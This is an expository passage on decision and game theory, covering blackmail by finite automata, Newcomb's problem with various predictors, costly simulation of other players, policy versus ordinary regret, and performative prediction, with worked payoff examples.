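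Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, points out that the complexity measure covers only the work of carrying out a strategy, so the person who picks the automaton may be as clever as anyone.

An automaton is connected if its opponent can lead it from any state to any other. The streak predictor is connected because an agent can build or break a streak at any time. A predictor that never fills the box again after the agent two-boxes once is not connected.

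### Blackmail with three states

Gilboa and Samet considered a repeated game in which one player can use any strategy and the other can use only connected automata. They proved that the unbounded player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other strategy against every such automaton. Only the long-run average payoff matters, so the unbounded player can experiment until it knows how the automaton responds. Because the automaton is connected, no experiment permanently reduces the payoffs available to the unbounded player.

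The opponent's dominant strategy can benefit the automaton's owner, who can foresee that the opponent will end up with the best reply to whatever automaton it meets. The owner can therefore choose an automaton whose best reply suits the owner. Gilboa and Samet call this "blackmail".

A small example shows how it works. It uses the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, with the strong player's payoff first:

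| | Weak player cooperates | Weak player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Strong player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Strong player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The weak player chooses this automaton, which starts in state 1:

| State | Automaton's action | Next state if the strong player cooperates | Next state if the strong player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Cooperates | 1 | 3 |
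| 3 | Defects | 1 | 3 |

If the strong player always cooperates, the automaton alternates between states 1 and 2, and the strong player gets 0 and 3 in turn, for an average of 1.5. If the strong player defects whenever the automaton cooperates, its payoffs cycle through 0, 4 and 0, for an average of 1.33. If it always defects, it gets 1. Every other plan is a mixture of these cycles, so its best reply is to cooperate in every round. The weak player then gets 4 and 3 in turn, for an average of 3.5, which is more than the 3 it would get if both players always cooperated.

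A larger automaton could gain more for the weak player by cooperating in just over a third of the rounds and defecting for longer after any disobedience. The strong player would then average barely above 1, and the weak player close to 3.67.

The strong player would be better off if it could not adapt. Suppose the weak player knew that its opponent would cooperate until the first defection and then defect forever. The weak player's best choice would be an automaton that always cooperates, and both players would average 3. The strong player averages only half that when it can find the best reply and the weak player knows it can.

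### Zero-sum games

Blackmail works only if the weak player can offer something in return for obedience, which it cannot do in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Gilboa and Samet show that in such a game the unbounded player can push the automaton's long-run payoff down to its security level, the most its owner could have guaranteed. This holds for any finite automaton, connected or not.

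In Matching Pennies, each player picks heads or tails, and the strong player wins 1 from the weak player if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. If the weak player is an automaton that does not randomize, it eventually repeats itself, so the strong player can learn to win every round, and the weak player ends up with −1 per round.

Fortnow and Whang trace the difference to whether the automaton's choice affects the most the strong player can get. In Matching Pennies, the strong player can get at most 1 whichever side the automaton picks. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can get 4 if the automaton cooperates but only 1 if the automaton defects, so the automaton can reward and punish it. Newcomb's problem is like the Prisoner's Dilemma in this respect, because the agent can get 11 when the box is full but at most 1 when it is empty.

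Ben-Porath asked how much larger an automaton has to be before its size matters in a zero-sum game. Both players now use automata, and each may choose one at random. If the weaker player has n states and the stronger has Q(n), the advantage disappears as n grows, provided that

ln Q(n) / n → 0.

The average payoff then approaches what the players would get from a single round of optimal play, which is 0 in Matching Pennies. The condition holds if Q(n) is n², n¹⁰ or any other polynomial.

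The weaker player defends itself by tossing a coin n times and playing the resulting sequence over and over. The larger automaton has Q(n) states, and its guesses depend on which one it is in when a repetition begins, so it has at most Q(n) ways of guessing the sequence. If n is 1,000, each way has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of getting 600 tosses right, so even an automaton with a million states will almost never do that well.

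However, a sufficiently large automaton can win. Ben-Porath constructs an automaton that identifies its opponent from the opponent's moves and then plays the best reply. It needs about n times as many states as there are automata of size n. Matching Pennies has 2^n × n^(2n) automata of size n, so the construction needs about 10^24 states to beat every ten-state opponent. These two results leave open what happens when Q(n) grows roughly as fast as 2^n.

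### Passwords and programs

Fortnow and Whang extended this work to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a general computer. They first dropped the requirement that automata be connected. An unconnected automaton can be "vengeful", meaning that it punishes an early move forever. Since the strong player does not know in advance which move will be punished, no strategy can be sure of avoiding it. Fortnow and Whang therefore required only that, after some finite number of rounds, the strong player's strategy do as well as any other that made the same opening moves. They proved that a computer program can meet this standard against every finite automaton.

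The program may need a very long grace period. An automaton with only 21 states can defect until its opponent has played a particular sequence of 20 moves, like a password. There are about a million such sequences, so whatever the strong player does, there is a password it will not have entered in the first million rounds. Until it enters the password, it gets at most 1 per round. In Matching Pennies, where the automaton cannot withhold a reward, the number of rounds needed grows only as a polynomial in the number of states.

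The weak player can do much more if it has a computer of its own. Suppose it can run any program whose time before each round is at most a polynomial in the number of rounds played. Fortnow and Whang construct a strategy of this kind for the Prisoner's Dilemma that punishes predictability:

1. The game runs in phases, and each phase is twice as long as the one before.
2. In each phase, the weak player tests one program. It runs the program for a set number of steps to see whether it outputs the move that the strong player made in a certain earlier round.
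3. If the program finishes in exactly that number of steps and gives the right move, the weak player defects for the whole phase. Otherwise it cooperates for the whole phase.

The tests eventually cover every program and every number of steps, and the weak player postpones long tests until it has time for them. If the strong player follows a program, some test will therefore catch it repeatedly. Each phase makes up about half of the rounds so far, so the strong player's average keeps falling back to 2.5 or less. A strategy that no program can compute could avoid every test and average 4.

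Fortnow and Whang note that their results for the Prisoner's Dilemma hold in any two-action game where the weak player can reward and punish. In Newcomb's problem, the matching predictor would leave the box empty for a whole phase whenever a test succeeded. An agent that follows a program would keep falling back to an average of 6 or less, although an uncomputable strategy could average 11.

In Matching Pennies, the strong player can beat any polynomial-time opponent by working through a list of all polynomial-time strategies. It assumes that the opponent is using the first one and moves on to the next whenever it loses a round. It eventually reaches the right strategy and never loses again.

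### The number game

Slepnev described a one-shot game in 2011 between a human and an agent that can simulate the human perfectly. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing.

The human only needs to know that the agent predicts well and picks the best reply, and does not have to simulate anything. If the human writes 9, the agent foresees this and writes 1, because any larger number would leave it with nothing. The human gets $9 and the agent gets $1.

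The agent treats the human's number as fixed, so the human in effect moves first. A commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* compared the game to playing Chicken against God. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. God knows that you will not swerve, so God has to swerve. Another commenter compared the human's reasoning to a binding commitment, because both remove options that the opponent would otherwise have to consider.

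The human's plan also works against an imperfect predictor. Suppose that when the human writes 9, the agent foresees it with probability p, and otherwise expects 5 and writes 5. Writing 9 earns the human 9p on average, while writing 5 earns a sure 5, so writing 9 is better if p is above 5/9, or about 0.56.

Some commenters denied that the agent loses anything, since it ends up with a dollar it did not have before. One asked why the agent could not modify itself to always write 9. That would help if the human learned of the change before choosing a number. If both sides commit to 9 without knowing about the other's commitment, both get nothing.

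In another example from the discussion, a rock resting on the accelerator of a car beats any intelligent driver at Chicken. The driver has to swerve even if, as someone objected, a rock has no preferences and so cannot win.

### When simulation has a price

The agent in the number game simulates for free. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can pay a fee c to learn exactly what the other will do. In their main example, Alice can trust a company's AI with $100,000 of savings or walk out. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are:

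| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the company would have the AI defect, so Alice would walk out. Suppose Alice can pay 7 to simulate the AI. If she always did, the company would always have it cooperate. But then she could save the fee by trusting the AI without simulating it, and the company would be tempted to have it defect again.

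The game therefore has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player wants to change alone, in which both sides randomize. The company defects 7% of the time, which makes the expected loss from blind trust equal to the fee. Alice simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts blindly, which makes the company indifferent between a sure 25 and a one-in-six chance of 150. Other fees give similar equilibria:

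| Fee | How often the company defects | How often Alice simulates | Alice's average | Company's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 5/6 | 22.5 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 5/6 | 6.25 | 25 |

Above a fee of 20, simulation is no longer worthwhile and Alice walks out. (She may also walk out at a lower fee if she expects the company to defect.)

As the fee falls, Alice simulates just as often and only the company's behaviour changes. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this is typical. Except at a finite number of fees, where the equilibria jump, changing the fee leaves the simulator's strategy the same and changes the simulated player's strategy linearly. They also prove that cheap simulation makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players whenever a lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, provided that ties between best replies do not matter.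 In zero-sum games, simulation can help only the simulator.

In other games, the simulator can lose. In this one, the simulator chooses the row and its payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player does better with Left whatever the simulator does, so the simulator replies with Down and gets 2. But a column player that expects to be simulated gets 1 from Left, because the simulator will reply with Down, and 2 from Right, because the simulator will reply with Up. It therefore chooses Right, and the simulator gets 1. When simulation is free, both outcomes are equilibria, so having the option to simulate can halve the simulator's payoff. If someone paid the simulator to simulate, only the outcome that is worse for the simulator would remain an equilibrium.

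Simulation can also hurt both sides. Kovařík and colleagues imagine two business partners, one of whom keeps the profits in an account with a four-letter password. The other partner is unlikely to guess it, since there are 456,976 possibilities. But if the other partner could easily simulate the choice of password, the account holder would expect theft and refuse to start the business.

### Private randomness

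The simulator in these games predicts even random choices, as an action-tracking predictor does. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a simulator that learns only the probability of each choice, as a policy-reading predictor does.

In their trust game, Alice deals with a robot that Bob has programmed. Cooperation pays each of them 20, and defection costs Alice 100 and pays Bob 100. Simulation costs 2. Suppose Bob submits a robot that always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would still trust it after simulating it. By the same reasoning, he can reduce the rate until Alice is indifferent between trusting the robot and walking out:

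20p − 100(1 − p) = 0, so p = 5/6.

At that point, Alice expects to gain nothing from trust, so she cannot recover the fee and stops simulating. The only equilibrium is again for her to walk out. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation cannot make both players better off in any game where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before choosing its own.

The deal can work if Alice can also trust the robot partially and the robot cannot tell when she does. Under partial trust, each of them gains 10 if the robot cooperates, while Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25 if it defects. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice prefers partial trust to full trust, which is worse for Bob. He therefore has a reason not to go below 88%, where full trust still earns Alice about 5.9 before the simulation fee. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually submits this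 robot and occasionally one that always defects, while Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts partially without simulating. Both make a profit when the simulation fee is low enough.

Private randomness also solves the problem of the business partners. A robot can generate the password at random, and a simulator that learns only the probabilities cannot steal it.

### Predictors without goals

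Newcomb's predictor is not trying to make money. As Kovařík and colleagues note in their paper on costly simulation, work on Newcomb's problem usually fixes the predictor's behaviour, for instance by having it always simulate the agent and respond to the result. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) also fixes the strategy of a simulator that tests an agent before deployment. This makes the simulator a source of chance events in a one-player game.

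The advantage of moving first does not depend on the first mover having goals. A strong player that adapts to the three-state automaton averages 1.5 whether a blackmailer chose the automaton or someone built it by accident. However, a blackmailer chooses harsh terms because it expects the strong player to accept them, so a reputation for refusing might get the strong player better terms. A predictor without goals does not choose its terms this way. If it responds only to past choices, the agent can do no better than adapt to it. Committing to refuse helps only if the predictor's rule takes the agent's policy into account, as when it fills the box for agents it expects to one-box.

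Alice sometimes trusts the company without simulating its AI, to save the fee, and the company sometimes defects because it might not be checked. If a machine simulated the AI every time, whatever the cost, the company would always cooperate. The cost of prediction would then matter only if it made the predictor less accurate.

Private randomness can even become more useful to the simulated player when the predictor cannot walk out. Bob's robot ruins the deal because Alice can leave when she has nothing left to gain. Demski's predictor with a 95% threshold cannot leave, so it keeps filling the box for an agent that one-boxes 96% of the time, and the agent keeps its average of 10.04.

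## What is lost when the prediction is treated as fixed

An agent can know exactly how often the opaque box is full and still choose badly, because it may assume that the box would be full just as often under a different policy. A model with this assumption treats the prediction as exogenous. To define the term exactly, let Π be the set of policies the agent compares, and let P(d | π) be the probability of a sequence of predictions d, one for each round, when the agent follows policy π. The prediction is exogenous in a model if

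P(d | π) = P(d | π′)

for every sequence d and any two policies π and π′ in Π.

Whether such a model is true depends on which policies are in Π. The observer in Bluecomb looks only at eye colour, so its predictions are exogenous for an agent that compares only ways of choosing boxes, but not for one that also considers wearing blue contact lenses.

The assumption can also enter through a Bayesian agent's prior. Meulemans and colleagues call an agent decoupled if it treats its own policy as separate from the world it makes predictions about. Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to turn out to be a one-boxer or a two-boxer, and equally likely to face a box that is full 90% of the time or one that is full 10% of the time. If these beliefs are independent, learning that it is a one-boxer doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the box, so it values one-boxing at 5 and two-boxing at 6.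 If it instead believes that one-boxers always face the first box and two-boxers the second, it values one-boxing at 9 and two-boxing at 2.

### Data from a single policy

As with the noisy predictors above, an agent whose probability p of one-boxing never changes cannot tell a policy-reading predictor from a coin that fills the box with the same probability q. If the box is full in x of n rounds, both models give that record the probability

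q^x (1 − q)^(n − x).

Bayes' rule never changes the relative weights of the coin and predictor hypotheses. An agent that starts with a weight of 0.9 on the coin and 0.1 on the predictor will have the same weights after a million rounds.

Forecasters face the same obstacle when their forecasts influence events. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe school districts that predict which students will graduate and give extra help to those at risk. If the prediction depends only on a student's record, two students with the same record always get the same prediction, so the data never show how either would have done with a different one. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) proves that data from one deterministic prediction rule cannot, in general, separate the effect of the record from that of the prediction.

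The agent can get better data by varying its policy. Suppose it one-boxes half the time for 100 rounds and then every time for the next 100. With α = 0.9, a policy-reading predictor fills the box about 50 times in the first block and 90 times in the second. A coin with the same bias throughout would almost never produce such a large gap. The bias might have changed between the blocks, but the agent can test this by choosing each block's policy at random. A coin that switched between the two rates independently of the agent's policy would match that policy in all of ten blocks only about once in 1,000.

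This test works if the predictor responds to the agent's current probabilities. If the predictor instead reads the agent's code, the plan to vary the policy is part of the single program it reads, and it may make the same prediction each time.

### The size of the loss

For any fixed q, two-boxing earns k more than one-boxing, so an agent with an exogenous model always two-boxes. Against a policy-reading predictor with accuracy α, it averages (1 − α)M + k, while an agent that always one-boxes averages αM. The loss per round is therefore

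αM − [(1 − α)M + k] = (2α − 1)M − k.

If the opaque box holds 10 when the predictor expects one-boxing, and the transparent box always holds 1, then at an accuracy of α = 0.9 one-boxing yields 9 on average and two-boxing yields 2. An agent that treats the prediction as fixed and takes both boxes therefore loses 7 on average. The loss grows by 0.2 with each further percentage point of accuracy, reaching 9 against a perfect predictor. With Nozick's original amounts and α = 0.9, the loss is $799,000.

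The loss is zero if the prediction really is exogenous. It is also zero if α is 0.55 or less, because no policy then does better than always two-boxing. Below 0.55 the formula is negative, and its size is what the agent would lose by one-boxing.

Estimating q more accurately does not help. As in the transparent game, a one-boxer that correctly estimates q at 0.9 will switch to two-boxing, which lowers q to 0.1. If the agent then corrects its estimate, it will still two-box.

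### Policies that a learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues prove that many standard reinforcement learners have the same difficulty, even though these learners don't explicitly model the predictor. They study Newcomblike decision processes, which are like Markov decision processes except that the rewards and the next state may depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. A process is continuous if this dependence on the policy is continuous.

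The learners are value-based, meaning that they estimate the reward that follows each action, adjust the estimate towards the reward they receive, and choose using these estimates. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate, except when it occasionally explores at random. A softmax learner gives every action some probability and favours those with higher estimates. Lowering a setting called the temperature strengthens this preference, and as the temperature approaches zero, the learner almost always takes the action with the highest estimate.

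Let V_π(a) be the expected reward of action a when the agent's policy is π. A policy π is ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability has the highest value of V_π. An agent that follows a ratifiable policy will not find an action that does better under that policy. Against a policy-reading predictor,

V_π(two-boxing) = V_π(one-boxing) + k

for every π, so the only ratifiable policy is always to two-box. Bell and colleagues use a perfect predictor and a transparent box that holds 5, so in their game the ratifiable policy earns 5 and the best policy earns 10.

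Their main theorem concerns a learner that eventually takes only the actions it estimates to be best, and whose estimates become accurate if its policy converges. If the policy converges, the limit must be ratifiable, meaning that no other action would be better under that policy. Otherwise, the accurate estimates would favor the better action and the learner would move away from the limit. Common methods such as Q-learning meet the accuracy condition in continuous processes if they try every action infinitely often and use suitable learning rates. At α = 0.9, such a learner can settle on two-boxing, which averages 2, but not on one-boxing, which averages 9.

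Every continuous process has at least one ratifiable policy, and in some games that policy is also the best one. In Death in Damascus, for example, the only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin, which is optimal. But in a coordination game, a ratifiable policy can be worse than the best one. Suppose the agent meets an opponent that draws its action from the same policy, and they get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing A is ratifiable, but so are always choosing B and choosing A with probability 1/3. A learner may therefore settle on B and get 1 instead of 2.

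A learner that stops exploring has to meet only a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes are equally good under its policy. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, including one-boxing. Suppose a learner starts with an estimate of 5 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing, and never explores. It always one-boxes, its estimate for one-boxing moves towards 9, and it never finds out that two-boxing would pay 10. It does better than a learner that explores and settles on two-boxing, but only because its initial estimates happened to favour one-boxing.

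Some optimal policies don't meet even this weaker condition. Against Demski's predictor with a 95% threshold, one-boxing 96% of the time is better than always one-boxing. But under that policy two-boxing pays 11 and one-boxing pays 10, so a learner with accurate estimates would not keep mixing the two actions.

### Learners that never settle

The theorem applies only if the policy converges, which it may not. In Death in Damascus, an ε-greedy learner that keeps exploring cannot converge, because to do so it would have to choose the two actions with equal probability, and it always favours one of them.

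Softmax learners can choose between two actions with equal probability, but they also fail in the Repellor Problem, a game that Bell and colleagues construct. It has three actions, and the only ratifiable policy is to take each with probability 1/3. Near that policy, the rewards favour whichever actions the agent already takes more often, so learning pushes the agent away from it. Bell and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on how the agent learns, its policy almost surely never converges.

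Bell and colleagues also ran simulations, including one of a version of Death in Damascus in which the agent gets 5 instead of 0 if it meets Death in Aleppo. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, which earns about 6.7 on average. A softmax learner played 5,000 rounds with a temperature of n^(−c) in round n, so a larger c means faster cooling. A run counted as successful if the learner's final estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5, since always going there would earn only 5. In 20,000 runs for each value of c, in steps of 0.025, the learner reliably found the mixed policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. The success rate had an unexplained kink at c = 0.5. Bell and colleagues did another 510,000 runs for each value in steps of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55, and these suggest that the kink was not due to chance.

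In the other simulation, the agent played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same action probabilities. A win was worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock draws every round, which is the best possible result, but it is not ratifiable because paper would then earn 1. Playing each move with equal probability is ratifiable and averages −3. Bell and colleagues show five runs of a softmax learner with temperature 1/log t in round t, and five of an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.01. The ε-greedy learners kept switching their favourite move, at longer and longer intervals. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither learner converges in this game.

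A learner whose policy never converges may still take each action in a stable share of rounds. For learners that become deterministic, all actions with a positive long-run share must have equal payoffs when each is always taken. In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing earns 9 and always two-boxing earns 2, so only one of them can keep a positive share, and the conditions that Bell and colleagues derive allow it to be either.

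An ε-greedy learner could settle on mostly one-boxing if it explores less and less and estimates each action's value as the average of all past rewards from that action. Suppose it has one-boxed for a long time, with an average reward of 9. Its rare experiments with two-boxing average 10, so it eventually switches. The predictor sees the new policy and usually leaves the box empty, so two-boxing now yields 2 on average. The estimate for two-boxing soon falls below 9, and the learner switches back. This cycle can repeat, with about one round of deliberate two-boxing for every seven experiments, since (7 × 10 + 2)/8 = 9. As experiments become rarer, the learner's average reward approaches 9. A learner that begins by two-boxing keeps doing so, because its experiments with one-boxing average only 1, compared with 2 for two-boxing.

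The first learner avoids the loss because its estimates are out of date whenever it switches. As a more dependable remedy, Bell and colleagues suggest estimating the value of whole policies rather than single actions. Agents in other work on Newcomb-like problems often do this, including the one Aryal and colleagues tested. However, Bell and colleagues note that value-based methods are much further developed, and that most real environments respond mainly to actions and only partly to policies.

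### Two kinds of regret

A predictor that remembers past choices raises a similar problem over time. Online learning is the study of agents that make repeated choices against an opponent who may be hostile. Researchers usually measure an agent's performance by regret, the difference between what the best fixed action would have earned and what the agent earned. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out that the usual definition makes little sense if the opponent reacts to the agent.

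Let r_t(a₁, …, a_t) be the reward in round t, which may depend on all actions so far. Ordinary regret replaces only the last action in each round and leaves the history as it was:

max over a of Σ r_t(a₁, …, a_(t−1), a) − Σ r_t(a₁, …, a_t).

Policy regret replaces the whole history, so it includes how the opponent would have reacted:

max over a of Σ r_t(a, …, a) − Σ r_t(a₁, …, a_t).

Consider the predictor that fills the box only after m consecutive rounds of one-boxing. With m = 10, an empty box at the start and 1,000 rounds, the two measures give opposite verdicts:

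| Agent | Total reward | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always two-boxes | 1,000 | 0 | 8,900 |
| Always one-boxes | 9,900 | 1,000 | 0 |

The two-boxer has no ordinary regret because the box was empty in every round, so one-boxing in any single round would have earned nothing. The one-boxer does have regret, because two-boxing in any round would have earned it 1 more, given its earlier choices. Ordinary regret, like an exogenous model, treats the prediction as fixed. Arora and colleagues note that an algorithm can keep its regret low by provoking the opponent into punishing every action equally, in which case it is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

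Low policy regret does not imply low ordinary regret either. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes an opponent against which no agent can keep both low. If the agent took the same action in the previous two rounds, it gets 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If its previous two actions differed, it gets nothing. Never switching is the best fixed plan, but it has an ordinary regret of 1/2 per round. The conflict disappears if the opponent pursues its own interests and both sides use learning algorithms that react only slightly to the last few rounds. The streak predictor reacts much more sharply, since two-boxing once empties the box for the next m rounds.

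### How much the opponent remembers

If the opponent's memory is unlimited, no algorithm can guarantee that its policy regret per round shrinks to zero. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent whose behavior depends only on the agent's first action. In Newcomb's problem, one such predictor fills all later boxes only if the agent one-boxes in the first round, and another fills them only if it two-boxes. Suppose the agent one-boxes in the first round with probability p and two-boxes from then on. It earns about 9 − 10p less per round than the best fixed action against the first predictor, and about 10p less against the second. Whatever p is, at least one of these losses is 4.5 or more.

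If the opponent remembers only the last m actions, the agent can recover from mistakes. Arora and colleagues compare this with Ryabko and Hutter's condition that an environment allow quick recovery. Their method turns an ordinary learning algorithm into one with low policy regret:

1. Divide the rounds into blocks longer than m.
2. Let the algorithm choose one action for each block, and repeat that action throughout.
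3. Give the algorithm only the average reward for the block.

Only the first m rounds of a block depend on what the agent did in earlier blocks. With m = 10 and blocks of 100 rounds, a block of one-boxing averages 9 if it follows a block of two-boxing, and 10 if it follows another block of one-boxing. A block of two-boxing averages at most 1.1. The algorithm can easily learn from these averages that one-boxing is better, without a model of streaks. If it chose separately in each round, it would rarely complete a streak, and two-boxing would look better.

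For a standard algorithm with two actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the method guarantees a policy regret of at most about

2.1 × (m + 1) × T^(2/3)

after T rounds. The regret per round therefore approaches zero, but slowly. With rewards of up to 11 and m = 10, the guarantee falls below 1 per round only after about 17 million rounds. An agent may do much better in practice, since the bound has to cover the worst opponent with that memory.

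Later work showed that 2/3 is the best possible exponent for such opponents. Dekel, Ding and Koren (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved this for agents that see only the reward of the action they take. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, proved it for agents that see the reward of every action. The second result applies here, because an agent that sees the contents of the opaque box knows the reward of both actions in that round. Regret can grow as slowly as √T against opponents without memory. After a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

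An agent can learn faster if it knows more about how the opponent reacts. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) considers opponents that respond to the learner's last m policies, as a policy-reading predictor with a memory would. The learner has a set of candidate models of the opponent's response. It follows the policy that looks best under the most favourable model consistent with the data, and changes policy when the data rule out that model or a time limit runs out. Its policy regret grows roughly as √T. The result requires the opponent's response to vary smoothly with the policy, so it covers a predictor that fills the box with a probability proportional to p but not one with a 95% threshold. The learner's observations must also be informative enough to identify how the environment works.

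Minimizing ordinary regret can leave both players worse off. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where players who minimize ordinary regret end up defecting and get 0.2 each per round. Two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move get 0.6 each, although their ordinary regret keeps growing with every round. The paper defines a version of policy regret that compares the agent with strategies that can react to the opponent. Liu and colleagues also object to the assumption that only the last m actions matter, because even if every player has a short memory, one early defection can set off a chain of replies that affects play long afterwards.

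### Forecasters who change what they forecast

So far the agent has treated the predictor as fixed. A forecaster can make the same mistake about the people it forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges high interest to customers it considers likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. The paper calls predictions performative if they influence the outcome they predict.

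Forecasters usually respond to such changes by retraining their model on new data. A model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, because it is already the best model for the data it produces. A model is optimal if no other model would have a lower average error when each is judged on the data it would itself produce. Stability is the forecaster's counterpart of ratifiability, since both hold the reaction fixed when comparing alternatives.

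Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. In one case, the forecaster announces that the probability of heads is 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is then 0.7 + 0.25θ. The forecaster wants to minimize the average squared error.

| Forecaster | θ | Announced probability | True probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.267 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.179 |
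| Optimal | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.170 |

A forecaster that starts with θ = 0 sees heads 70% of the time and raises θ to 0.2. Heads then comes up 75% of the time, so it raises θ to 0.25, and so on until the announced and true probabilities agree at 0.767. The optimal forecaster instead announces a probability 0.1 above the true one. This makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the total error even though the announcement is wrong.

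The gap is small in this example, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together under certain conditions. One condition is that the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means it curves upwards everywhere, like a parabola. Newcomb's problem does not meet this condition, because for a fixed q the agent's average reward is a straight line in p. The stable and optimal policies are at opposite ends of that line. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable solutions can also be far from optimal in forecasting, and they identify cases in which a forecaster can minimize its true error directly.

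Much of the research has nevertheless concentrated on stability, because it is easier to find and check than optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a forecaster can confirm that a model is stable using only the data that model produces. To confirm that a model is optimal, the forecaster has to know how the population would react to every other model. Likewise, an agent that always two-boxes has enough data to see that two-boxing is ratifiable, but no data on how it would do if it always one-boxed.

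Even stability can be hard to achieve. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), retraining converges quickly if the population reacts weakly, but if it reacts strongly, finding a stable model can be at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Gabriele Farina and Juan Perdomo showed that any learner with low ordinary regret is nearly stable on average, no matter how the population reacts. This fits the example of the two-boxer, whose ordinary regret is zero.

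If people act only when a forecast crosses a threshold, there may be no stable model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example with an optimal model but no stable one. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients with a predicted risk of death above 70%. One kind of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. A forecast of 90% leads to extra care, so 20% of these patients die. The retrained model then predicts 20%, the next patients get no extra care, and 90% of them die.

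The most accurate forecast in this example is exactly 70%, which is just too low to trigger extra care. The risk of death is then 90%, so the forecast is off by 20 percentage points. Any higher forecast would trigger extra care and lower the risk to 20%, giving an error of more than 50 points. A forecaster that accounts for its influence and cares only about accuracy would therefore choose the forecast that leads to the most deaths. An agent in Newcomb's problem wants the reward itself, so using its influence can only help. Hudson's forecaster has a different goal from the hospital's, so its ignorance of its own influence may protect the patients.

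### When the exogenous model is the better choice

An exogenous model also leaves the agent much less to estimate. In Newcomb's problem, it has to estimate only q. If the prediction may depend on p, an agent that compares 101 values of p and has no formula connecting them has to estimate 101 probabilities, and try every policy long enough to do so. Longer games have far more policies. If an agent makes one of two observations before each of ten choices between two actions, there are 2,046 possible sequences of observations at which it has to choose, and so 2^2046 deterministic policies. Treating the environment as fixed lets the agent apply what it learns about one action to every policy that includes that action.

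The exogenous model is correct when the prediction does not depend on the agent's policy, as with a coin flip, a program that always leaves the box empty, or a predictor with α = 0.5. In these cases, an agent that one-boxes gets 1 less in every round than it would by two-boxing.

Agents can easily come to believe in influence they do not have. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on the records of an expert stock trader. The expert has private information, buys when the price is about to rise and sells when it is about to fall, and always makes a profit. The records do not contain the private information, so the model learns that both buying and selling lead to a profit. When the model trades by itself, it picks at random and is wrong half the time, but it still predicts a profit whatever it does.

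An agent in Newcomb's problem can make this mistake by studying other players. In the earlier example with two types, a type B agent that ignores its type will expect to get 9 from one-boxing, because that is the average for all one-boxers, but it will get 0. It would have got 1 by treating the prediction as fixed.

Douglas and colleagues show that further training on the model's own actions corrects the trader's error. The type B agent would also learn quickly that its box is always empty. But experience does not correct every false belief about one's own influence. An agent that always one-boxes because it believes a predictor reads its policy will see exactly what it expected, even if a biased coin actually fills the box 90% of the time.

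When the data cannot decide, the agent has to compare the costs of the two mistakes. Suppose it gives a weight w to a policy-reading predictor with accuracy α and the remaining weight to a coin. Compared with always two-boxing, always one-boxing gains (2α − 1)M − k in the first case and loses k in the second. It is the better choice on average if

w > k / [(2α − 1)M].

At α = 0.9 the threshold is 1/8, so the agent should one-box even if it thinks the exogenous model is six times as likely as the alternative. At α = 0.6 the threshold is 1/2. With Nozick's amounts and α = 0.9, the threshold is 1/800.

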